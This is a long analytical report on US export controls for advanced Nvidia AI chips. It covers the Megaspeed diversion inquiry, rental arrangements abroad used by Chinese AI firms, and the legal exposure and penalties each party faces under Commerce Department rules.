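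The email alarmed the agents, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), an extract from a New York Times article. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken procedure and might have tainted the case. In this account, Commerce's work stopped suddenly in late 2025, and officials quickly moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) also reports that the Justice Department requested the pause.

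The joint statement makes the transfer sound routine. The two departments said Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation "following" the June 2025 check, but they gave no date and didn't mention the call, the email or a pause. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a transfer in December also follows a check in June. Prosecutors often ask an agency to hold back while they build a criminal case, so the pause alone isn't evidence of interference.

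A BIS spokesman said the agency "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to follow the rules and hadn't directed them to share information with Nvidia. Commerce hasn't said who gave the instruction to go through Kessler, or whether it affected the investigation.

Such an instruction can be reasonable. When a company's top lawyer is calling the head of an agency, a single point of contact reduces the risk that an agent will reveal something confidential. But agents in a diversion case may need to ask the chip maker dozens of small questions about serial numbers and repairs, and getting a political appointee's approval each time would slow them down. The instruction came after Teter's call, but that doesn't show that the call caused it. Better evidence would be a draft of the instruction that gives its reason, or a request to Nvidia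 that the agents prepared and never sent.

Congress is now looking into the matter. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025, about a year after the department had begun doing so. Interest grew in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who isn't related to him. Some US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but China denies that she is a spy. *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China's spy agency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report about contacts by other executives. The allegations may help explain why she sought out Jensen Huang, but they are not evidence of where any chip went.

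The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP interviewed Jensen Huang on 1 December and Teter the next day, both under oath. The two men disagreed about when Huang learned of the "no sell" listing. Teter said that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the decision, while Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). The disagreement bears on how Nvidia was run, and perhaps on whether it misled anyone in October 2025, but much less on whether Megaspeed broke export rules. Teter replied "I don't think I know that even today" when asked whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

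Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed under Singaporean law over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says that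 Huang left on 30 August 2025 and that its business is lawful.

The finding about Huang doesn't clear the company. A declaration can be false even if there isn't enough evidence that a particular executive was responsible for it, and the police may still find that someone else was. The finding also doesn't settle any question under US law, because Singaporean offences have their own legal tests.

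The warning may be more useful to BIS than the finding. The police concluded that Huang had hidden how much influence she had, and BIS would want to know whether she had given the same account to Nvidia, Aivres or BIS's own agents. The Straits Times' report doesn't say whom she misinformed.

Malaysia announced in July 2025 that it would require permits for exports and transfers of Nvidia chips. Officials can therefore check for permits covering any servers Speedmatrix sent abroad after that date. If it sent servers without one, Malaysia can bring a case under its own law rather than US law. But Speedmatrix had received its 200 or so known shipments by June 2025, so servers could have left Malaysia before the permit rule. Those servers would appear only in ordinary customs records, where a smuggler may have described them as something else.

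### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List, with publication in the Federal Register two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the names:

- Under Singapore: Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions.
- Under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International.
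- Under Thailand: Megaspeed (Thailand).

BIS gave "7Road International" as an alias for both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies. BIS listed three companies under Malaysia, but Malaysia accepts only two of them as Malaysian, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Hanya 2 syarikat Malaysia disenarai AS* (2026). The third is probably PT Megaspeed International, since Indonesian company names usually start with "PT".

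The stated ground for the listing is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised uses or users. BIS didn't say that any diversion had taken place, or name any chips or sites. A committee from several departments made the decision, and didn't have to prove a violation as a prosecutor would. The listing therefore shows that officials were worried enough to act, but it adds no public evidence about what Megaspeed did. The licence requirement for all seven companies covers everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of refusal.

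Apex is a subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to CNBC's report on the listing. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights. If Alibaba is Apex's ultimate parent, the headquarters test already required a licence to sell Apex covered chips. The main effect of the listing on Apex is to extend that requirement to everything else subject to the EAR, including ordinary network equipment.

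With the Affiliates Rule suspended until January 2027, the listing doesn't automatically cover any other companies that Megaspeed owns.

The listing came 17 months after the June 2025 check and about two weeks after the case became front-page news. Waiting can avoid alerting a company that might then hide evidence, but that reason was weak here because the agents had already interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department may have asked BIS to hold off, or BIS may have acted only because of the publicity. No public evidence shows which.

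### Applying the four questions

Reporters have identified two technology parks in Johor that host Megaspeed's hardware, but nobody has published a count. To locate the chips, investigators would need serial numbers from Nvidia, Aivres and any other sellers, and a list of the sites where Megaspeed says the servers are. They could then check a random sample of the servers. If 1,000 of 17,000 were missing, a sample of 50 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing server. Until someone does this check, or prosecutors produce their evidence in the Super Micro case, smuggling remains an allegation.

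**Who ultimately owned the buyer?** On paper, Tan owned Megaspeed through his shell company. If he was the real owner, Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, but it could still have had a Chinese headquarters if its directors ran it from Shanghai. If Tan was a nominee for Alice Huang, the ultimate parent test still wouldn't clearly cover Megaspeed, because she is a person, not a company. The test would cover Megaspeed if Tan or Huang was acting for a company in China, such as 7Road. A private agreement about Tan's shares, if there is one, could settle who the real owner was.

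The first known shipments arrived in June 2024, when the headquarters test was in force and depended on what the seller knew. Aivres exported most of Speedmatrix's servers, so Nvidia's 2023 review of Megaspeed doesn't establish what the exporter knew, and Aivres' file could be more important than Nvidia's. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to The New York Times.

**Who uses the computing power?** The human resources manager said that most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese, and the data centres appear to serve customers in China remotely, though neither is proof. Most such rentals needed no licence before 19 November 2026, but since then even a little use by Chinese companies could require one. The 758 H100s that would put one data centre over the remote access threshold equal less than 0.6% of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. If Megaspeed was already supplying that much, it has until 17 February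 2027 to get a licence, although its place on the Entity List makes approval unlikely.

Investigators may have the most evidence about what each party told the others and the government. BIS has Nvidia's sales records and its interview with Huang, and the export declarations for Aivres' shipments should list the servers' intended recipients. Singapore's police have already found that Huang gave inaccurate information about her role. If Megaspeed described its owners or customers differently to Nvidia, Aivres and BIS, prosecutors could have a false-statement case even if the servers never left Johor.

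## Judging arrangements in which the chips stayed where they were shipped

Megaspeed is hard to judge partly because nobody has shown publicly where all its chips are. In several other reported arrangements, the chips seem to be where the seller sent them, and a Chinese company uses them over a network. Most of what we know about these arrangements comes from journalists citing unnamed sources, so the judgements below could change if the contracts become public.

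### Moonshot and the party in Thailand

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused it on X of breaking US export rules to build the model. He wrote that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an American model, but that does not affect whether the chips needed a licence.

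"Acquired" and "accessed" have very different legal consequences. If Moonshot acquired servers, somebody needed a licence to deliver them anywhere outside the United States, either because the destination was China or because of where Moonshot is headquartered. But if Moonshot only accessed a Thai company's servers, the rental generally needed no licence, because any training of K3 took place at least four months before the remote access rule.

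News reports soon blurred the difference. A caption in Quartz (2026) says that Moonshot acquired the servers in Thailand, which would make this a purchase abroad. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, writes that the company got around Chinese import controls as well as US export controls. That makes sense only if some of the servers entered China, in which case somebody probably smuggled them. Kratsios didn't say where the acquired servers were, so his statement fits either version. He didn't name the Thai party either, so outsiders can't look up its owners or find out how many chips it has.

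Nvidia's customers began receiving GB300 systems in the second half of 2025, after BIS had announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. If a seller delivered some to a Moonshot subsidiary abroad before 31 May 2026, it could argue that it thought the headquarters test had lapsed, but it couldn't use that argument to excuse sending them to China.

Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment on the accusation. Schwartz reported in The Information that a BIS spokesperson confirmed the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting access to advanced US chips. Moonshot wasn't among the seven companies that BIS put on the Entity List over chip diversion in November, though BIS may not have finished its investigation.

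The most important missing fact in the Thai part of the accusation is what the Thai party told its supplier. If it bought the GB300s for a general cloud business and Moonshot became a customer later, the rental looks lawful. If it had already promised the machines to Moonshot and certified that it would use them itself, the arrangement would be structural evasion. If Moonshot secretly controls the Thai party, the sale needed a licence under the headquarters test.

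### The servers in Qingyang

In November Bloomberg published details of financing documents that name Moonshot as the customer for another set of chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises those details. The contract covers 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips, which would be 256 chips at eight per server. The rent is 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. The owner, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

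This is a rental contract, but it isn't a structural route, because the servers are in Qingyang, in western China. Sending them there required a licence, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had one. The rent, which Bloomberg estimated at roughly 350% above the going US rate, is also a warning sign, because few customers would pay that much if they could easily rent the same chips in Japan. Nvidia and Super Micro both said they don't do business with the firms involved.

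The documents don't confirm what Kratsios said. The parties signed the deal in August, a few weeks after K3 came out, so K3 can't have been trained on these servers.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Its denial could be true, because Lingmeixin used the Moonshot contract as security for a 200 million yuan bank loan and so had a reason to invent or exaggerate a deal with a famous customer. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Somebody could have removed it to correct a false entry or to hide a true one. Bank records showing whether Moonshot paid any rent would help settle the matter.

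### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that it had gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* says that a company in Jakarta operates them. PC Gamer gives the chain of sales: Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, and Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200s to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. A full rack holds 72 chips, so the numbers agree:

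32 × 72 = 2,304

PC Gamer also says the chips "made their way to China", which would make this a smuggling case. The Jakarta version is more convincing, because INF Tech wouldn't need an Indonesian operator for racks it had in Shanghai. It is also fairly easy to check from the site's electricity use. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts when busy, so 32 of them need nearly 4 megawatts. If the site has never come close to using that much, some of the racks may be elsewhere.

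The argument that this was lawful is simple. An Indonesian company bought the chips when sales to Indonesia needed no licence in practice. INF Tech wasn't on the Entity List, and BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power wasn't an export.

But according to the Journal's sources, Indosat bought the servers after it secured INF Tech as a customer. If Aivres knew about that contract, BIS could argue that it sold the chips "for" a Chinese company. Aivres is in California, so BIS can subpoena its emails about the sale without Indonesia's help.

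Indosat's own ownership could also have made a licence necessary. In the merger that formed the company in 2022, Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong each took half of the holding company that controls it. Hong Kong counts as part of China under the export rules. If that was still the structure when Aivres made the sale, and if a company can have two ultimate parents, the sale needed a licence no matter who rented the racks. If a company can have only one, whether Indosat's ownership triggered the requirement depends on which group really controls it, which the two groups' accounts may show. Even if the sale lacked a required licence, Indosat could probably have kept using the chips under BIS's May 2026 guidance, which provides relief for bona fide data centre operators.

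The seller's Chinese connection matters less. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres' parent company, but the headquarters test applies only to the recipient.

The judgment depends on what Indosat told Aivres about its customers, which is not known. If Indosat said that a Shanghai company would use the racks, there was no deception, although BIS might still say that Aivres needed a licence. If it promised to use them for Indonesian customers when it already had an undisclosed contract with INF Tech, that looks like structural evasion. A private agreement giving INF Tech the racks at the end of the lease would also change the judgment, because INF Tech would look like the real buyer.

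If the service is still running, it also has a deadline. Using the B200's TPP of 36,000, which is if anything slightly low for a GB200, the total is:

2,304 × 36,000 = 82,944,000

This is almost seven times the remote access threshold, and finance and health care models aren't recommender systems. If INF Tech can use all the racks, Indosat has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

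Datasection is a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI data centres in 2024. Benzinga (2025) reports that the company owns Nvidia B200 chips near Osaka and rents out their computing power. Its customer is reportedly Tencent, a Chinese internet company headquartered in Shenzhen.

Datasection has announced unusually detailed figures. According to an article on MEXC, it agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200s for the Osaka site for $272 million, backed by a three-year contract worth $406 million. A second three-year contract, worth $800 million, was for a data centre in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300s would cost $521 million. Together these come to 15,000 chips and just over $1.2 billion in contracts, matching the totals in the Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech.

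The evidence that the customer is Tencent is good but not conclusive. The Financial Times relied on several people familiar with the matter. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, Barron's had one source, who learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan. Datasection says only that the user is one of the world's largest cloud companies. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied "I don't say yes; I don't say no" when asked about Tencent, Asianet Newsable reports.

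Tencent rents from Datasection through an intermediary, which W.Media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* identifies as NauNau Japan, a Tokyo company. NauNau Japan accounted for 30.5 billion yen of Datasection's revenue in the year to March 2026, practically all of what Datasection earned from AI infrastructure. An investigator who looked only at Datasection's main customer would find another Japanese company rather than Tencent.

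Asianet Newsable quotes a statement that the export rules allow such clouds "by design". Stocktwits says the ban stops Chinese companies from owning the chips but not from using them through a cloud. That was a fair summary of how the rules worked in practice, although BIS technically controlled shipments rather than ownership.

The price gives some idea of whether this is a real rental. If the Osaka contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock for three years, it covers 131.4 million chip-hours:

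$406 million ÷ 131.4 million = $3.09 per chip-hour

That was a fairly ordinary price for a long contract in 2025. The contract is worth about one and a half times what the chips cost, and Datasection has to pay for the building and electricity out of it. It also presumably keeps the chips afterwards, when they should still be worth something. This suggests that Datasection is running a business and not just lending its name to a purchase by Tencent.

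On the other hand, one customer's contract made the purchase possible, and that customer may use most of the machines. If the contract lets Tencent or NauNau take the chips after three years for a token price, the arrangement looks more like a purchase in instalments. Whether the contract has such a clause is the most important fact to establish. An investigator should also ask what Datasection told its suppliers. If Datasection knew that Tencent was the user and named NauNau as the end user to keep a supplier from asking questions, the intermediary would be part of a structural evasion. If it named NauNau because that is the company it has a contract with, and answered truthfully when asked who was behind NauNau, the intermediary is probably harmless.

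Military use could also have required a licence. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and Tencent rejects that label. The listing gives a supplier reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that Tencent used the Osaka chips for military intelligence.

A later order may be riskier for the supplier. W.Media reports that in May 2026 Datasection agreed to pay the Taiwanese manufacturer Compal $325 million for 635 servers, containing 5,080 B300s, for a data centre in Japan. By then, newspapers had been naming Tencent for months. Compal would find it hard to claim it had no idea a Chinese company might use the servers, although the reports were about other sites. Whether Compal needs a licence depends largely on when it ships them. It probably needed none if it shipped them in October 2026, but it does need one if it ships them in January 2027 knowing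 that they will give Tencent more than 12 million TPP. The 90 days allowed for existing services won't help, because they don't cover new chips.

The 5,000 B200s in Osaka have a total TPP of 180 million, 15 times the threshold. Datasection will therefore need a licence to keep serving Tencent there after 17 February, unless Tencent uses nearly all of the chips for recommender systems. Tencent runs social media apps, so some of its work may qualify, but it also trains language models.

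### New customers in Europe and Malaysia

Hess (2026) reported on 6 November 2026, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, that Moonshot was looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe. "Neoclouds" are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference (running finished models) but also asked about clusters for training.

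A European operator that started the service before the remote access rule came in generally needed no licence. One that starts it now needs a licence if the computing power exceeds 12 million TPP, and having discussed a deal in early November doesn't make it an existing service. The rule applies even though Moonshot mostly wants inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule is aimed at computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and the threshold covers both.

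These operators would struggle to plead ignorance, since Moonshot is widely known in the industry to be Chinese. Several contracts just under the threshold would be suspicious, especially if the customers were new companies in Singapore or Dublin. Moonshot could lawfully sign small contracts in its own name with unconnected operators, but signing them through front companies that denied having a Chinese owner would be structural evasion.

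Asia Times has reported that ByteDance and Alibaba use chips in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance's use needs to be sorted in the same way. For each site in Malaysia, the investigator should first find out whether a ByteDance subsidiary or an independent operator bought the servers, because the headquarters test covers only the subsidiary's purchase. If the operator secretly promised to hand its servers over to ByteDance, the rental would be a disguised purchase.

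### Legal status by date

The table covers only top-tier chips that nobody lied to get and that have no link to weapons or military intelligence. "Operator" means a data centre company in Southeast Asia, Japan or Australia with no Chinese headquarters or parent.

| Period | Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Sale to an operator | Rental to a Chinese company | Reported arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
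| Before 17 November 2023 | Generally no licence | Generally no licence | No licence | None of those above |
| 17 November 2023 to 12 May 2025 | Licence needed if the seller knew about the parent | No licence. Disputed if the operator bought the chips for one Chinese customer | No licence | Megaspeed's first known shipments |
| 13 May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | Disputed. BIS says a licence was needed throughout | No licence in practice. Disputed if the operator bought the chips for one Chinese customer | No licence | INF Tech in Jakarta; Tencent in Osaka; probably much of Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand |
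| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | Licence needed | No licence in practice. Disputed if the operator bought the chips for one Chinese customer | No licence | Moonshot's enquiries in Europe; perhaps the end of its work on K3 in Thailand |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the operator has a US parent and the seller reports the sale. Elsewhere, needed if the seller knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, with a grace period for existing services until 17 February 2027. Disputed if the service hasn't changed | INF Tech and Tencent, if they are still using the chips; any new Moonshot contract in Europe |

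An arrangement can belong in more than one row, because whether the seller needed a licence depends on when the chips were shipped, while whether the operator needed one depends on when it provided the service. INF Tech's engineers, for example, may be using its racks in Jakarta under different rules from those in force when the racks arrived.

The disputed entries in the third column matter most for the Indonesian and Japanese cases, because both operators seem to have had a Chinese customer before they bought the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's wording doesn't settle the dispute. Its May 2026 guidance first says that sellers need a licence to export chips "to" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, then two paragraphs later says that the requirement applies when the chips are "for" such companies. Crowell & Moring paraphrase this as "destined for", which sounds more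 like delivery than use.

A seller that read the guidance in June 2026 therefore had some warning that BIS might consider the operator's customer as well as the operator. Aivres had no such warning when it sold the racks to Indosat, and neither did whoever supplied the Osaka chips in the summer of 2025.

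## Choosing the consequence: charges, penalties, blacklisting or wider licence rules

Suppose a Californian server maker sells $100 million of H200 servers to a Malaysian data centre company in September 2026, and BIS later finds that a company in Shenzhen secretly controlled the buyer. The sale needed a licence, and nobody had one. BIS can fine the seller, but the seller may have been deceived. The Shenzhen company probably arranged the deception, but US courts can't easily reach it, and the servers are still running. The right response depends on what the government can prove and whom it can reach.

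| Step | Who decides | What they need to show | Time | How the target can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Prosecutors, a grand jury and a court | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Months to years | Trial and appeal |
| Civil penalty | BIS | A violation, on the balance of the evidence | Often three years or more | Hearing before an administrative judge, then a decision by the head of BIS |
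| Temporary denial order | BIS | A violation is imminent | Days or weeks | Appeal after the order takes effect |
| Entity List addition | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk | Weeks to years | Written request to the same committee |
| Letter to a named seller | BIS | An unacceptable risk in a particular use or user | Days | Ask BIS to reconsider, or apply for a licence |
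| Licence condition | BIS and the departments that review applications | A reason for concern | As long as the application takes | Negotiate, appeal or give up the sale |
| Licence rule for a country | BIS, in practice with the White House | A policy judgement | Can take effect at once | Public comments; very limited court review |

### Criminal charges

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. A general federal law lets a court raise the fine to twice what the defendant gained, so a seller that made $20 million on the servers could face a fine of $40 million.

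Prosecutors would have to show that a particular defendant knew about the Shenzhen company and knew the sale was illegal. If the seller's sales director had a copy of the private agreement giving the Shenzhen company control, they would have a good start. If the only evidence of control is loans and shared directors, a jury might accept that the Shenzhen company was the parent but doubt that anyone in California knew it.

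Charges are also harder to pursue when the defendant is abroad. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. It has treaties with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Forging a certificate probably meets that test, but hiding a shareholder from an American supplier may not. An indictment can still be useful, because the defendant risks arrest on any foreign trip and other suppliers can learn from the charging papers what to look out for.

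### The civil maximum for a $100 million sale

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $374,474 after the inflation adjustment of January 2025. For the servers, the calculation is simple:

2 × $100 million = $200 million

Splitting the sale into smaller shipments doesn't lower the maximum penalty. Ten shipments worth $10 million each would be ten violations with a maximum of $20 million each, which is the same $200 million total. Very small shipments would raise the maximum. If the seller had sent $100 million worth of parts in 1,000 shipments of $100,000, twice the value of each would be only $200,000, so the fixed sum of about $374,000 would apply to each shipment, for a total of about $374 million.

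BIS rarely starts from the maximum penalty. Its penalty guidelines, revised in September 2024, base the starting figure on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation. A case is more likely to be egregious if the company acted wilfully or recklessly, if managers knew about the violation, or if the sale seriously harmed national security.

| Starting figure for a $100 million sale | The company disclosed it | The company didn't |
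|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $50 million (half the transaction value) | Up to $100 million (the transaction value) |
| Egregious | Up to $100 million (half the maximum) | Up to $200 million (the maximum) |

BIS then adjusts the figure. It lowers it if the company cooperates, for example by handing over foreign emails that BIS couldn't have obtained with a subpoena. A good compliance programme and a clean record also reduce it. The guidelines used to attach percentages to some of these factors, but the 2024 revision removed the percentages, so a company's lawyers can no longer predict the discount very precisely.

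A disclosure has to reach BIS before the government learns of the violation from someone else. A company that finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't disclose it may also pay a larger penalty, because BIS treats that decision as an aggravating factor. If the violation looks wilful, the company also has to consider prosecutors, since a disclosure to BIS alone may not earn credit with the Justice Department.

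The deceived seller in the example may be strictly liable for the unlicensed sale, but it might pay nothing, because BIS closes most voluntary disclosures with a warning letter or no action. If the sales director knew who the real owner was and BIS found out through a subpoena, the starting figure for the penalty could be $200 million. BIS generally has five years to bring a case, which would be until September 2031 for a sale in September 2026.

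The Malaysian buyer could also owe a penalty for causing the unlicensed sale or for lying. But if it has no money or business in the United States, BIS may never collect it.

### Cadence and Applied Materials

Two recent settlements turned on a foreign affiliate, and one of them also involved a customer's false name.

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. From 2015 to 2021 its Chinese subsidiary sold about $45 million of products to "Central South CAD Center", an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. According to the Justice Department, a sales manager at the subsidiary told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. In July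 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil penalty to about $95 million, but the agencies credited part of these amounts against each other's penalties, so Cadence paid a little over $140 million in all.

Applied Materials makes machines for chip factories. It sent ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly. The subsidiary then shipped them to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020. BIS counted 56 unlicensed shipments worth about $126 million. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments and therefore the most BIS could normally have asked for. Applied said that the Justice Department had closed its own investigation without bringing charges.

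The cases are a good guide to the amounts at stake. They also show that a US company can't avoid liability by having a subsidiary make the sale. They are less helpful for a case about a hidden parent, because both customers were on the Entity List. BIS had to show who the customer was, but not who controlled it. Both companies also settled, so no judge had to decide a dispute about ownership or computing power. In both cases the American seller paid, while the Chinese customers kept what they had bought, although they may struggle to get it serviced.

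### Denial orders

A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from supplying them with those items. For a company that depends on American technology, this is much more drastic than a fine. In April 2018 BIS activated a seven-year order against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement. Within a month ZTE said its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

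BIS can impose a denial order at the end of a civil case, or for up to ten years after a conviction for an export offence. It often includes a suspended order in a settlement and activates it only if the company breaks the terms.

*Temporary* denial orders are faster. BIS can issue one for up to 180 days without warning the company, and can then renew it. BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. If the Malaysian buyer in the example expects another 200 servers next week, BIS has a strong case. If the buyer already has all the servers it wants and is renting them out, BIS will find it harder to identify an imminent violation, though since November 2026 it could point to an unlicensed service above the remote access threshold.

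BIS can extend a denial order to "related persons", meaning people and companies connected to the target by ownership, control or business ties, if necessary to prevent evasion of the order. This is useful against a group that hides behind nominees. But BIS has to identify each related person and normally has to notify them, so the order doesn't automatically cover a company that the group sets up later.

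### The Entity List

Apart from letters, the Entity List requires the least proof of the measures aimed at a particular foreign company. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, controls the list. It can add a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

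This makes the list well suited to structural cases. BIS may have loan records and evidence of shared directors that point to Shenzhen, but not the private agreement that would prove control, because it is kept there. This evidence might not be enough for a penalty, but it could easily be enough for a listing. The committee also doesn't have to find the chips before it lists a company, as its listing of Megaspeed and six other companies showed.

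The low standard also makes mistakes more likely, and they are difficult to correct. A company can ask in writing to be removed, but it may never see the evidence against it, some of which may be classified. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Companies also have little recourse in court. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, partly because the Act excludes the usual legal route for challenging an agency.

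A listed company's owners can also start again under a new name. BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, in June 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded a server company, Nettrix, about six months after the listing. BIS didn't list Nettrix until March 2025. If the Affiliates Rule were in force, it would cover some new subsidiaries, but not a company whose founders hold the shares themselves.

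A trading company can start again much more easily than a data centre, because it needs a bank account and a mailing address rather than a building, a power contract and hundreds of tonnes of equipment. BIS has sometimes listed addresses as well as companies, starting in June 2024 with eight Hong Kong addresses that many shell companies had used. Listing a data centre's address would make it harder for a new operator to take over the building and carry on, but could also cut off any innocent companies that rent space there.

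A listed company keeps the chips it already has. It may have trouble getting spare parts and software updates, but a well-stocked operator can keep going for years. It is also unclear whether a listing stops a company from renting someone else's chips, because a listing restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and BIS traditionally did not count computing power as any of these. If the listed company has a Chinese parent, the remote access rule may apply, but only above 12 million TPP.

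Malaysia seems to have gone further on this point. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the government told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host the seven listed companies or lease capacity to them. The article calls this both a request and an order. An order would close much of the rental gap inside Malaysia, but operators could decline a request.

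### Letters and licence conditions

BIS can also send a seller an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular product, customer or use. BIS doesn't have to propose a rule or accuse anyone of a violation, and a letter can take effect on the day it arrives. In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In May BIS sent letters about sales to China to Cadence and its main competitors, then withdrew them about five weeks later as part of a trade truce.

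A letter works well when a few sellers control the supply. In the example, BIS could write to the Californian company and require a licence for any further server sales to the Malaysian buyer, while agents continued to look for the private agreement. After that, the seller couldn't claim ignorance. However, a letter binds only those who receive it. The buyer could turn to a distributor in Taiwan, which would have no easy way to learn of the problem because BIS doesn't normally publish its letters.

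BIS can use licence conditions to influence what happens after a sale. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, for instance, an applicant must certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register.

Licence conditions like these can make a structural case much easier to prove. Without one, BIS has to show that a data centre's Chinese customers had more than 12 million TPP. If the licence requires a customer list every six months, BIS only has to show that the list was false or late. These conditions still depend on somebody reading the lists and visiting the sites.

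For the $100 million sale, the best response to a deceived seller is probably a warning and a letter about future orders. BIS could list the Malaysian buyer and the Shenzhen company while prosecutors looked for whoever signed the false papers. If the seller took part in the deception, a large civil penalty would be easier to win than a conviction and would still hurt the seller financially.

### Licences for whole countries

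Since 19 November 2026, top-tier chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have needed a licence whoever the buyer is, unless the American exemption applies. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If data centre companies moved their orders to the Philippines in response, the government could add that country to the list fairly quickly.

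The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the risk of diversion in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one part of the rule and "unacceptable" in another. These are different claims, since a country with a huge data centre industry may have more diversion than its neighbours even if nearly all of its operators are honest.

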